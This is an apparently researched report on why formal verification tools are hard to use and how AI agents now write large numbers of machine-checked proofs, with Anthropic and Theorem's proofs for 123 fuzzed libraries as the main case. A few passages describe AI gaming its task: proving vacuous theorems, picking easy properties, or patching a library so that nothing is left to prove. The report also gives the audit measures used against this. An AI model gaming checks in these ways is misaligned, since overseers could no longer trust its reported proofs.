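Oliveira and colleagues found a case of this kind on Stack Overflow, although most people in their survey reported no major trouble with `modifies`. Asked about further problems, survey participants mentioned poor error messages and slow tools most often, seven times each. To help with failed proofs, 83.9% wanted readable counterexamples, which are concrete values that make the proof fail. A counterexample would help if the code were wrong. In `Close`, however, it might show `key` referring to a different array, which never happens when the program runs, and the user would still have to work out why Dafny could not rule that out.

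LiquidHaskell's error messages could be hard to understand even for simple syntax mistakes. Six of the newcomers wrote round brackets where the tool expected curly ones, and got the message "Cannot parse specification: unexpected "-" expecting bareTyArgP". The minus sign was correct, and bareTyArgP is a name from inside the tool. Other messages pointed to the wrong line. All seven experienced users had trouble with error messages too, so practice doesn't solve the problem. One of them complained that the tool reported that 5 is not less than 4, which was true but didn't explain what was wrong with the program.

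Experts get around poor error messages by experimenting. One Verus expert begins by adding `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept everything after it. A user can then narrow down which step fails by moving or replacing such assumptions. This works only if the verifier is fast. The Verus experts ran it about nine times a minute on average, and the F* experts ran theirs more than three times a minute. Sixteen of Brugger and colleagues' 29 interviewees were concerned about speed, and one got annoyed after ten seconds.

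Larger programs can take far longer. A former LiquidHaskell user remembered a complete check that took about five hours. Sometimes most of the checking time is spent outside the solver. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025) reports an example that LiquidHaskell took three minutes to check, although the solver queries took only 11 seconds on their own.

Proof assistants usually show what remains to be proved after each step, which gives their users more information. Still, *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of research on verified software, described debugging tools for proof assistants as "few and far between". *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification* (2026) describes an attempt to show the state of an automated verifier's proof directly in the source code. The developers tested a prototype with six experts on a program of about 40 lines.

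### Finding lemmas

A lemma is a proved statement that people can reuse in other proofs. In Jain and colleagues' study, two F* experts each solved the task of finding the elements that two arrays share, without duplicates. One used existing lemmas and a function that removes duplicates, and finished in about 14 minutes with 30 lines. The other wrote several lemmas about sorted lists from scratch, which took 97 lines and about five more minutes.

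To reuse a lemma, people have to know that it exists and that it is strong enough for their purpose. Another F* expert tried to use a library function for filtering lists but found its specification too weak, so they rewrote the function with a stronger one. Three LiquidHaskell newcomers didn't know which built-in functions already had specifications, and five had trouble remembering which named types they could use. A study of 30 Rocq and Lean users by Shi and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues summarise, found that people rely heavily on outside resources.

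Many ordinary libraries have no specifications. One LiquidHaskell user dealt with this by keeping two sets of imports, one with annotated libraries for the proof and one with the standard libraries for the running program. The proof then holds for the running program only if both sets of libraries behave the same way.

### Why a proof can fail after a harmless change

A proof that used to pass sometimes fails after a change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming a variable. This problem, called proof instability, mostly affects automated verifiers and comes largely from how SMT solvers handle statements about "every" number or object.

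Suppose a program relies on an array being sorted:

for every i and j with 0 ≤ i ≤ j < n, a[i] ≤ a[j]

The solver can't try every pair, because n could be any number. Instead it uses a trigger, a pattern that determines when it applies the statement to particular values. Here the pattern could be a[i] together with a[j]. If the problem contains a[3] and a[7], the solver adds the fact that a[3] ≤ a[7], provided both positions are in the array. If the proof needs a fact about a[5] but a[5] doesn't appear in the problem, the solver never adds that fact and the proof fails. Adding an apparently pointless assertion that contains a[5] can then make the proof succeed.

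A trigger can also apply too often. The same property could be written like this:

for every k with 0 ≤ k < n − 1, a[k] ≤ a[k + 1]

If the trigger is a[k], then when a[3] appears, the solver compares it with a[4]. That comparison mentions a[4], so the solver compares a[4] with a[5], and so on without end. Rustan Leino and Clément Pit-Claudel, in *Trigger Selection Strategies to Stabilize Program Verifiers*, call this a matching loop and identify such loops as an important cause of instability.

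Real proofs can involve thousands of facts, and the solver has to decide which to use first. Renaming a variable can then cause a failure like this:

1. The verifier produces the same formula with a different name in it, and perhaps with its parts in a different order.
2. The solver's rules of thumb rate several options as equally good. It picks between them by their order or internal numbering, which the new name can affect.
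3. Before the change, the solver happened to reach the few useful facts early. Now it first works through many irrelevant ones, each of which can set off more triggers.
4. The solver runs out of time, and the verifier reports a failure, although the program is as correct as before.

#### How often it happens

*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that measures instability. The tool takes a query (a question that a verifier sends to the solver), makes many variants with the same meaning and runs the solver on each. A query counts as stable if almost all variants succeed, unsolvable if almost all fail, and unstable if the results are mixed. Of 17,043 queries from six verification projects, 2.6% were unstable; in the worst project, 5.0% were. Zhou and colleagues also found that upgrading the solver often made projects less stable.

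These percentages are small, but a project needs all its proofs to pass. If a project has 1,000 queries, 26 of them unstable, and each unstable query independently has a one in ten chance of failing after a solver upgrade, the chance that all 26 pass is 0.9²⁶, or about 6%.

The rate of unstable queries depends on the tool. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) used Mariposa on projects written in Verus, and describes Verus programs as more stable than those of similar tools. One project had no unstable queries out of 363, and another had 5 out of 1,472 (0.34%). Figures for finished projects probably understate how much instability developers encounter, because developers tend to repair unstable proofs when they notice them.

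*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) tested two solvers, Z3 and cvc5, on 60,000 variants of queries in which only the order of the statements was changed. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. For difficult queries from one type of model checker, the rate for Z3 reached 29%. The queries came from model checkers, bug-finding tools and a solver competition, so the rates may not apply to tools like Dafny.

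To compare easy and hard queries fairly, Evans and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the running times, σ, by their mean, μ:

CV = σ / μ

Even by this measure, queries with longer average times were less stable. Some queries took nearly 16 minutes in their original order and almost no time in their best one. The authors suggest looking for fast orderings instead of merely consistent ones.

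#### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to give the solver fewer facts. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to irrelevant facts, and offer a tool called Shake that filters them out. A filter can also remove a fact the proof needs. Many users already hide facts by hand, and eight of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees said this helps with speed or instability, but it means doing part of the solver's work themselves.

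Another remedy is to put every query into a standard form, so that names and order no longer matter. Evans and colleagues explain that finding a perfect standard form is a very hard problem, but that a method from 2025 works in most cases. A standard form can't prevent failures after a change to the program's meaning, and one that happens to be slow will be slow every time.

Developers can also wait until a proof breaks and then fix it. *Cazamariposas*, by Zhou, Shah and colleagues, describes a tool that diagnoses individual unstable proofs and suggests repairs. The developer still has to deal with the interruption. A team can instead rely less on solvers by moving to a proof assistant, as Cedar's developers did with their models, but then people usually have to write more of the proof themselves.

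These remedies mostly work around the solver. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* suggests that developers should often fix the solver instead. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues traced the instability of all 11 queries they studied to solver bugs, wrong settings or mistaken expectations of the solver. Eleven queries are too few to tell how much instability has these causes, but they show that some of it is avoidable. In *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, Shah, Zhou and colleagues propose that the annual solver competition score stability as well as speed, which would give solver developers a reason to improve stability.

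### Maintaining proofs

Many changes to a program do require somebody to update the proof. Twelve of Brugger and colleagues' 29 interviewees raised this problem, and eight complained about instability. One LiquidHaskell user added a single property to a data structure in existing code, and the tool marked everything as wrong. Instability makes such repairs harder because the developer can't be sure which failures are real. It also caused the delayed releases at AWS.

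The interviewees recommended verifying code that rarely changes, but also starting early, because code is easier to verify if its authors write it with the proof in mind. These recommendations conflict because code changes most in its early stages, so a team that starts early will have to redo many proofs. Interviewees also suggested keeping proofs small and repairing them as soon as they fail. Eleven of them set up their projects to re-run checks automatically after changes. Such checks would have caught the false lemma in libcrux if they had included the slow proofs.

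Proofs also affect colleagues who don't write them. Fifteen interviewees found it hard to communicate with people who don't know verification. One recalled engineering teams that refused to accept automatically generated code because "no human would write this". Others objected to annotations that cluttered their code.

A change elsewhere in the program can also make a proof useless without making it fail. Verified code usually relies on assumptions about the unverified code around it, for example that callers never pass a negative length. If somebody changes a caller so that it passes one, the verifier reports no error because it never checks that caller. Brugger and colleagues found that people mostly check such assumptions through code reviews and tests.

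## Attempts to make verification usable by ordinary engineers

People who work on formal verification disagree about why its tools have stayed hard to use. Some blame the researchers who built them, while others blame a lack of customers, a shortage of experts, or the difficulty of specifying what a program should do. These explanations call for different remedies, from better design to more training.

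### Why usable tools stayed rare

Galois, a US company that develops verification tools, argues in *VERSE* that such tools are hard to use because earlier methods were developed "by and for proof experts", with no serious study of how conventional engineers could use them. In an abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, whose operating system runs on seL4, similarly calls the remaining obstacles "largely self-inflicted". He lists over-promising, tools that are painful to use and barely work together, and a habit of staying in the lab instead of supporting customers.

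*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this view. It describes a search for tools that engineers at the defence company BAE Systems could use on existing C++ code. The survey excluded academic papers because few linked to a tool and many of those links were dead. In Frama-Clang, a verifier for C++, a five-line loop that adds up the numbers 0 to 9 needed seven lines of annotation. The postcondition still required only that the result be greater than 0, although the answer is 45.

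The engineers didn't want to learn an annotation language. They preferred static analysers, which search code for likely faults without annotations. However, on a short decoding program with several known memory bugs, two analysers found nothing, while three others gave 1, 3 and 17 warnings. The one that gave 17 missed a memory leak that another caught. On BAE's own code, the tools together produced over 160,000 reports, about 40,000 of them about library code. Engineers who avoid annotations may therefore have to sort through many warnings instead.

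Some of the difficulty at BAE would have remained even with better design, because the documented requirements described the whole system. Li and colleagues had to work out for themselves what each function should do before they could write its contract.

Other explanations are economic. A panel at the seL4 Summit described a deadlock in which nobody invests in better tools without a market, the market doesn't grow until authorities require verification, and authorities won't require an immature technology. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds a free-rider problem. Verifying a popular open-source library would benefit all its users, but its maintainers would bear most of the cost.

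Unwillingness to pay does not seem to be the main obstacle to adopting verified software. Firefox adopted free verified cryptographic routines, but miTLS, a verified implementation of the TLS protocol that took ten years to develop, has seen little use even though it is also free. Programs call miTLS differently from OpenSSL, so developers would have to rewrite their programs to switch.

Regulation can also reduce demand. An early draft of the EU's security standard for operating systems didn't mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified system would still have had to pay for weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. June Andronick, who has an interest in the matter because she heads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed three additions that would let proofs count as evidence. The drafters accepted all three, though the standard is not yet final. Sales of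 verified systems after December 2027, when the law behind the standard applies in full, will help test the economic explanation.

The US defence department also reports a shortage of experts. In *Provable Security* (2026), Shull, an official responsible for software research, lists this shortage alongside policies that fail to reward verification and what he considers the misconception that it is prohibitively expensive. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) argues that proof assistants are too mentally demanding for most people, and that their best results came from years of tedious work by a few very talented people.

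The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the contest's first year produced 725 handwritten harnesses, which are small programs that specify what a verifier should check, and more than 50 longer proofs. The Foundation describes this as the limit of manual work. But a shortage of experts is partly a result of bad tools, since better tools would need fewer experts.

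A final group thinks specifications would be hard to write with any interface. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* points out that much of what people expect from old software is recorded only in emails, bug reports and other scattered messages, where an AI agent may never see it. In a comment on the post, the researcher Adam Chlipala replies that this will matter less in the long run, because AI could redesign a whole nuclear plant around the goal of producing electricity safely instead of reconstructing the requirements for one of its controllers. Another commenter argues that a specification is easy to write when it covers the right boundary. For example, "No program in the sandbox can write to a file outside it" is a short rule, even though a full specification of the underlying Linux system would be enormous.

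The commenter's point is strongest for software whose only purpose is to isolate programs or protect a secret. It helps less with software whose detailed behavior customers already rely on. AWS, for example, had to preserve the quirks of its old authorization engine, which no short rule would have captured.

### DARPA's PROVERS programme

DARPA, which ran the helicopter trials, now funds a programme that aims to make formal methods accessible to non-expert engineers with little disruption to how they work (*PROVERS*). The 42-month programme has three phases. A red team attacks the resulting systems, and a separate research centre evaluates the tools.

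DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) explains how the agency planned to measure progress:

- **Users.** Experts may help without limit in the first phase. In the third, developers with an ordinary degree and no training in formal methods must demonstrate the tools themselves.
- **Friction.** The evaluators may measure how much effort it takes to adopt a tool and to keep using it.
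- **Repairs.** The teams change their systems' requirements about eight times over the programme, and the evaluators record what percentage of the proof lines somebody has to fix by hand.
- **Range.** The evaluators count how many kinds of property each tool can prove, such as correctness or isolation.

DARPA based its hopes for automatic repair on Amazon's s2n, another implementation of TLS. Over a year, the proofs adjusted automatically to all but three of 956 code changes, and Amazon's proof engineers handled the rest. But the percentage of lines repaired by hand can understate the work left, because a few lines could still take an expert weeks.

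ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024) reports a $6 million contract for BAE, which led to the study of its C++ code. Galois is developing CN, a language for writing specifications next to C code. Programmers can test their code against these specifications before they attempt a proof. Carnegie Mellon University's *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software* describes a grant for tools that would let non-experts prove properties of their own code.

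The aerospace company Collins leads a larger team, INSPECTA, which includes Carnegie Mellon, Proofcraft and the engineering firm DornerWorks. Hardin (2025), in *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation*, describes a chain of tools that works roughly like this:

1. An engineer draws a model of the system and gives each component a contract, which states what it assumes and what it guarantees.
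2. A model checker tests whether the contracts fit together. If one component guarantees an output below 18 and the next assumes an input below 20, they do.
3. The HAMR toolchain generates the outline of each component in Rust, with the contract translated for Verus.
4. The engineer writes the rest of the component, and Verus checks it against the contract.
5. seL4 isolates the components when the system runs, so a fault in one can't undermine the proof of another.

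When two contracts are incompatible, the model checker produces a counterexample. A language model explains it and suggests a repair, which the model checker then tests. The engineer still has to write the contracts, or at least judge whether they are right.

#### Results so far

In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) had an AI assistant write the contracts too. They tested it on the Isolette, an infant incubator temperature controller that is a standard teaching example. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, first worked for more than 33 minutes without completing one block of contracts. The team then gave it written rules drawn from verified examples. One rule turns "if X, then the output shall be Y" into a contract that assumes X and guarantees Y.

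With these rules, the assistant produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of English requirements. In a second experiment, it repaired about 17 errors in the application code and passed every check in under 20 minutes, with a person giving only high-level approval. These results are weak evidence of how it would perform on other systems, because the Isolette was both a source of examples and the test. The team's recordings also show that the successful run used a newer version of the model than the failed one. The code was written in a subset of Scala. Tahat and colleagues list support for Rust on seL4 and a trial on DornerWorks' system as their next steps.

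In a more realistic test of CN, Galois used it to verify an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed DornerWorks system, as Gus O'Hanley of Galois described at the seL4 Summit. The proof relies on simplified descriptions of seL4's system calls and on a model of the device that Galois reconstructed from a datasheet. The project shows that CN can handle real C code, but because Galois did the work itself, it doesn't show that DornerWorks' engineers could have used CN on their own.

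DARPA does not appear to have published scores for any of its usability measures. The third phase, in which the experts step back, should provide the most relevant evidence. Meanwhile, the defence department is drafting five levels of assurance that it could write into contracts. According to Shull, the first level requires only an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture, the third requires memory safety, and the fifth requires proofs of full correctness and of security against defined threats. This would give suppliers a reason to start with cheap methods and could help break the deadlock between buyers and toolmakers.

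### Agents that operate the tools

Another approach leaves the difficult interface as it is and has an AI agent use it. In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described how an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to formalise an old research paper in Lean. The agent wrote 2,535 lines and got about halfway through the plan, while the engineer wrote almost no Lean. It usually corrected its own mistakes because Lean's error messages are strict and detailed. Occasionally it misunderstood a concept and built further work on the misunderstanding, which only someone with experience of proof assistants could fix. These rare mistakes took up so much time that Galois thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

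By 2026 agents needed much less supervision. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of short prompts and the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building AI agents. The model described the code formally in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, and produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which parallel tasks run.

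Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but dispute that such a proof shows the code is correct. The proof covers only the formal model and the specification, and in this case AI wrote both. In their example of a queue shared by several tasks, somebody has to decide before proving anything whether the important property is memory safety or the order in which items leave the queue, and whether a request for memory can fail. An agent that makes these decisions unsupervised may choose a property that is easy to prove.

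The objection matters less for finding bugs than for showing that none remain. Developers can confirm a suspected bug by running the real program, so a wrong model wastes only some of their time. A proof of correctness has no equally simple check.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) proposes that developers write assertions, statements that should hold at a given point in the program, in the language they already use. At the push of a button, an AI-based verifier would tell them whether the assertions hold and support its answers with a proof about formal models of the program and its environment. The answers should be accurate in practice, but the paper acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee they apply to the real program.

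### Translating the program by fixed rules

One way to meet the objection is to keep AI out of the translation. *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs* (Valim, 2026) describes Lynx, a tool for the programming languages Erlang and Elixir that translates code by fixed rules. The developer states properties, called laws, in Elixir. Lynx translates each law and the functions it uses into Lean, which then checks a proof about the translated code. If the translator has a bug, its developers can correct the rule once and fix every affected program, whereas an AI model may make a new mistake each time.

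Valim gives the example of a function that adds up a list of whole numbers. Its two laws are:

sum([ ]) = 0

sum(l) + sum(r) = sum(l ++ r) for all lists l and r of whole numbers

Here [ ] is the empty list and ++ joins two lists. An Elixir programmer can read both laws easily. Most Elixir programmers couldn't write the proof of the second, which takes about 25 lines of Lean, but they could leave it to an AI agent because Lean would reject a faulty proof.

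The programmer still has to notice what the laws leave out. A function that returned 0 for every list would satisfy both laws. A third law, that the sum of a list with one number is that number, would exclude it. Programmers can also run the laws as ordinary tests, which may reveal a wrong law before anyone tries to prove it.

Lynx has proved that encoding data with Erlang's JSON library and then decoding it returns the original data. Users have to trust Lean's kernel, the translator, and Lynx's model of how Erlang runs programs. Valim warns that the project is young and users should expect bugs.

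### Testing the model of CPython

Andrews and Zhang let AI write the translation but tested it heavily. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) describe how agents running Claude Opus 5.5 worked through the source code of CPython. Each function goes through four steps:

1. An agent copies the function into Lean line by line, including its error messages and the way its numbers wrap around.
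2. The copy and the real function run on at least 50,000 tricky inputs. Any difference means that the copy is wrong.
3. The agent states something that should always be true and proves it. If it turns out to be false, the agent proves that instead, which can reveal a bug.
4. A second agent compares the work with the original and tries to find fault with it.

By November 2026 the reviewing agents had accepted 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython. The project had 613,318 lines of Lean and had led to 418 bug reports. Most concerned small problems, but about 55 described ways ordinary Python code could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

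The first attempt had gone badly. The team asked the agents to prove at least one thing about every function, and they did, but a later review found fewer than half of the functions it checked acceptable. One theorem about a function that counts items said that if the function returns a number, the number is at least zero. A function that always crashes satisfies that too. The reviewing agent now asks of every theorem whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy it. The results for five files show how much this changed:

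| Part of CPython | Functions | Accepted at first review | Accepted at last review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes (`typeobject.c`) | 142 | 0 | 135 | 5 |
| Generators (`genobject.c`) | 56 | 1 | 56 | 5 |
| JSON (`_json.c`) | 48 | 31 | 45 | 5 |
| General operations (`abstract.c`) | 43 | 9 | 41 | 2 |
| Enumerations (`enum.py`) | 39 | 21 | 37 | 9 |

In the seventh review of `enum.py`, the total fell from 34 to 29. When a reviewer finds that an accepted theorem is wrong about real Python, the team withdraws it and everything that relied on it.

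Tests on the copies alone did not catch every mistake, so the team also runs each accepted statement against real Python. In the copy of the JSON encoder, for example, requests for memory always succeeded, which led to a valid proof of a statement that is false for the real encoder. A second agent judging the statements can also miss mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Verus in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

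The CPython project therefore gives much better evidence than an unchecked model, but weaker evidence than a proof about code that a reliable translator produced. CPython's developers needed little knowledge of Lean, and they can deal with the bug reports without reading any proofs.

### Proposals for funders

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* tries to estimate how large a program funders could afford to verify. Based on seL4, it assumes that effort grows with the square of a program's length. For a program of n lines, and AI that makes the work s times faster, the estimate is:

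20 × (n / 10,000)² / s person-years

Verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years even if AI made the work ten times faster. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* therefore recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, such as the SQLite database, and planning how to get people to adopt the verified versions. Funders willing to take more risk could instead try to advance AI enough to verify programs of over a million lines.

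The formula is a rough guide because it is based on a single kernel whose parts are unusually hard to separate. Its assumptions about AI also look dated. A speed-up of 3 to 10 times seemed most plausible for the next few years, but CryptoProver has since far exceeded that on a cryptographic library. Neither the formula nor that result includes all the effort of writing specifications.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* focuses more on people. It proposes an international fellowship and a two-to-three-month online course that would teach software engineers to use AI-enabled tools and recognise worthless proofs. It also proposes libraries of reusable specifications and rewards for finding bugs that make verification tools accept false statements. The post reports that an AI model found confirmed bugs of this kind in Z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus. Chlipala would rather fund universities,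 and bets that individual US research groups now train more people well for this work than all AI-safety fellowships combined. He also invites funders to contact him.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* calls for benchmarks of AI-written proofs, more unified tools, and work on critical systems. Galois would be well placed to receive funding for this work. Benchmarks would still be useful, provided they measure whether the specification is right as well as whether the proof passes.

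The proposal that best addresses unwritten requirements is to send experts to the organisations that run the software. A company or city could apply for three or four engineers, who would use AI-enabled tools to make one of its systems more secure. They could ask the staff what the system is supposed to do, which an agent working only from the code can't do. Galois did similar work on the Ethernet driver and kept to a tight budget by verifying DornerWorks' existing C code instead of writing a new driver.

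## Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Few open-source libraries have a specification, and nobody can send engineers to question the maintainers of all of them. But many maintainers write fuzz tests. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published a project that used such tests as specifications. Claude proved properties of the compiled machine code of 239 test programs from 123 libraries. All the libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

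The libraries' maintainers did not have to annotate their code or learn a proof tool. But the specification is narrow, because a fuzz test uses a library in only a few ways.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzzer feeds its random bytes to a library through a small program known as a harness. For a library such as cJSON, which reads and writes the JSON data format, a simplified harness could look like this:

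```
test(in, n):
    tree := parse(in, n)
    if tree ≠ nothing
        delete(tree)
```

The fuzzer runs this program repeatedly with new bytes and reports every crash. The harness relies on a rule that suits nearly every library: no input should make it crash. It doesn't state what the parser should return for any input.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project gets from such a harness to a proof:

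1. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V processors. The program contains all the code it needs and loads nothing else when it runs.
2. The compiler also inserts checks that stop the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't, or does something that the C language leaves undefined.
3. A tool combines the finished program with Theorem's formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
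4. Claude writes a proof of the statement in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that one.

Without the inserted checks, a program with the faulty copy loop from the first section could write past its buffer and never crash. The checks make the program crash on such a write, so a proof that it never crashes also rules out such writes.

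AddressSanitizer, the tool that inserts the memory checks, can miss an invalid access that lands inside another buffer in use, and a theorem that relied on it alone would not rule out that error. The checks also slow programs down, so users normally run a build without them. Lim and colleagues mention in passing that a proof can also show two builds to be "trace-equivalent", meaning that they take the same visible steps. If these are the builds with and without checks, the result for the first also holds for the second.

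Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, a harness may compress its input, decompress the result, and stop with an error if the decompressed data differs from the input. A proof that this check never fails shows that the library returns the original data for every input the theorem covers. As with lean-zip, functions that never compress anything would also pass, but that matters less here because the library was already in use before anyone tried to prove the theorem.

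### What the theorem covers

For each of the 239 test programs, the theorem has roughly this form:

for every input x shorter than 64 MB, every memory layout m and every sequence r of operating-system responses that the model allows, running the program on x, m and r ends in a normal exit

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. It also rules out infinite loops, although the theorem sets no time limit. The program has more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, compared with 2⁵⁴ for Dijkstra's multiplication instruction.

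The size limit matters for faults that appear only with large inputs. Suppose a program reserves 256 bytes of memory for each byte of input and stores the total in a 32-bit number. With an input of 2²⁴ bytes, or about 17 MB, the total reaches 2³² and wraps round to zero, so the program reserves far too little. A fuzzer would probably miss this, since fuzzers mostly use short inputs to save time, but the proof would fail. If the program reserved only 32 bytes per byte of input, the total would wrap at about 134 MB, which is above the limit, so the theorem would be true even though the program had the fault. The project's tool can generate a statement with a higher limit, but Claude then has to repeat the proof.

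The theorem also assumes an unusual setup. Theorem's models cover RISC-V processors and single-threaded Linux processes, and the test programs use musl, a small C standard library. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge, according to Leip, that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, a larger C library that programs usually load when they start. A compiler for x86 produces different machine code from the same source, so the theorem does not apply to the copy of cJSON on an ordinary laptop.

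The RISC-V proof is still good evidence about the x86 version. Most mistakes in C source code end up in every compiled version, so a mistake that could crash the x86 version would usually have made the RISC-V proof fail. The exceptions are faults that depend on the processor, the compiler or the C library. Faults that involve several threads are a bigger gap, because a single-threaded model can't represent them.

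### Why the proofs are so long

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026). The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. seL4's original proof had 23 lines for each line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer relative to the program.

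Much of the difference comes from working on machine code. In the copy loop, the line `dst[i] := src[i]` needed one short argument, that i is less than cap. The compiled version computes two addresses, loads a byte and stores it. Its proof has to track which register holds i and show that the addresses are correct and that the store doesn't change other data the program needs later. The inserted checks add more instructions, and each program also contains the parts of the C library that it uses. People who write proofs by hand also have more reason than Claude to keep them short.

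Nobody has to read the proofs, but running the AI that writes them costs money. Lim and colleagues' suggestions for further work include making proofs cheaper to generate and reusing them when several programs contain the same code.

### Bugs and patches

Claude found hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years even though the libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz. OpenNET gives the example of a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Other bugs were logic errors. According to Lim and colleagues, some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

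A proof attempt can find such bugs because considering large inputs takes no more effort than considering small ones. To show that a write is safe, Claude has to prove that its address lies inside the buffer. If it can't, the remaining conditions describe what a harmful input would have to look like, and Claude can try to construct one.

Claude could also have cheated by patching the library so that there was nothing left to prove. For example, a JSON parser patched to reject every file would never crash. The project therefore penalised patches, logged them all for audit, and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. If a patch makes the parser reject files with more than 1,000 nested lists, and Claude proves that the parser behaves as before on all other files, the maintainers only have to decide whether any user needs the rejected files.

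If Claude patched a library, the final theorem describes the patched version. People who run an older release don't get the guarantee, and that release has at least one known bug.

The project also included two proofs that went beyond showing that code doesn't crash. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the published standard RFC 1950. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it behaves as CPython does. That proof needed a description of Python's behaviour, but Andrews and Zhang point out that no precise one exists, so in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. As a check, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850. OpenNET describes the differences as known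 edge cases.

### Which property of which program

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) welcomes proofs about machine code but argues that they solve only a small part of the problem. The models of the processor and of Linux processes are large, and a mistake in either could make a proof worthless. He argues that a reported bug is easier to trust because anyone can run the program and see it fail.

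A mistake in these models could affect many of the 239 theorems at once, but people need to check the models only once for all of them. They can, for example, run the same instructions on the model and on a real chip and investigate any difference. Leip similarly points out that each new proof spreads the cost over more programs. Every new test program, however, comes with its own harness, and somebody has to judge whether that harness tests anything useful.

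Keles also wants people to say which property of which program was proved, instead of just calling software "formally verified." When experts spent years on a proof, others could assume that the property was worth proving, because the experts' reputations depended on it and reviewers examined the work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, which means that few of the new proofs will get that kind of review. He gives Anthropic and Theorem credit for stating their assumptions and limits.

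Smith's headline describes 123 libraries as verified, but the theorems are about 239 test programs that use those libraries. The difference matters because the test programs don't use the libraries in all the ways that other software does.

### Calls that the fuzz test never makes

Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that lets a program open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The stream h contains h.cap bytes, and h.pos counts how many the program has already read. In simplified form, the read function is:

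```
read(h, buf, len):
    if h.pos ≥ h.cap then return 0
    if len > h.cap then len := h.cap
    copy len bytes into buf, starting at position h.pos
    h.pos := h.pos + len
    return len
```

The fuzz test opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. On that first read h.pos is 0, so the third line correctly limits the request to the size of the stream. Claude could prove that this test never crashes on any input under 64 MB.

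If another program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, h.pos is 40 on the second call. The request for 40 bytes is smaller than h.cap, so the function doesn't shorten it and copies the bytes at positions 40 to 79. The last 16 lie outside the stream. The limit should have been h.cap − h.pos, or 24 bytes. The theorem covers only programs that read once, although reading a stream in pieces is normal.

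Lim and colleagues constructed this example, but they also measured how much of each real library the fuzz tests use. The proofs for 32 libraries and programs were public, and the team wrote new harnesses for 29 of them. The table gives the share of each library's public functions that appear in the harness.

| Library | Lines of code | Original fuzz test | New harness | Rules about call order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
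| cJSON | 4,002 | 6.5% | 100% | 5 |
| libpcap | 46,453 | 9.4% | 88.7% | 4 |
| leptonica | 144,883 | 10.2% | 97.5% | 2 |
| zstd | 50,891 | 30.3% | 90.4% | 13 |
| bzip2 | 5,871 | 33.3% | 100% | 5 |
| zlib | 17,445 | 58.0% | 93.2% | 6 |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% | 8.1 |

The 6.5% for cJSON means that most of the functions a programmer can call from the library never appear in the test, so the proof offers little assurance for a program that uses them. The proof may still cover more than 6.5% of cJSON's code, since one call to a parser can run a large part of a library.

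#### Harnesses for any legal use

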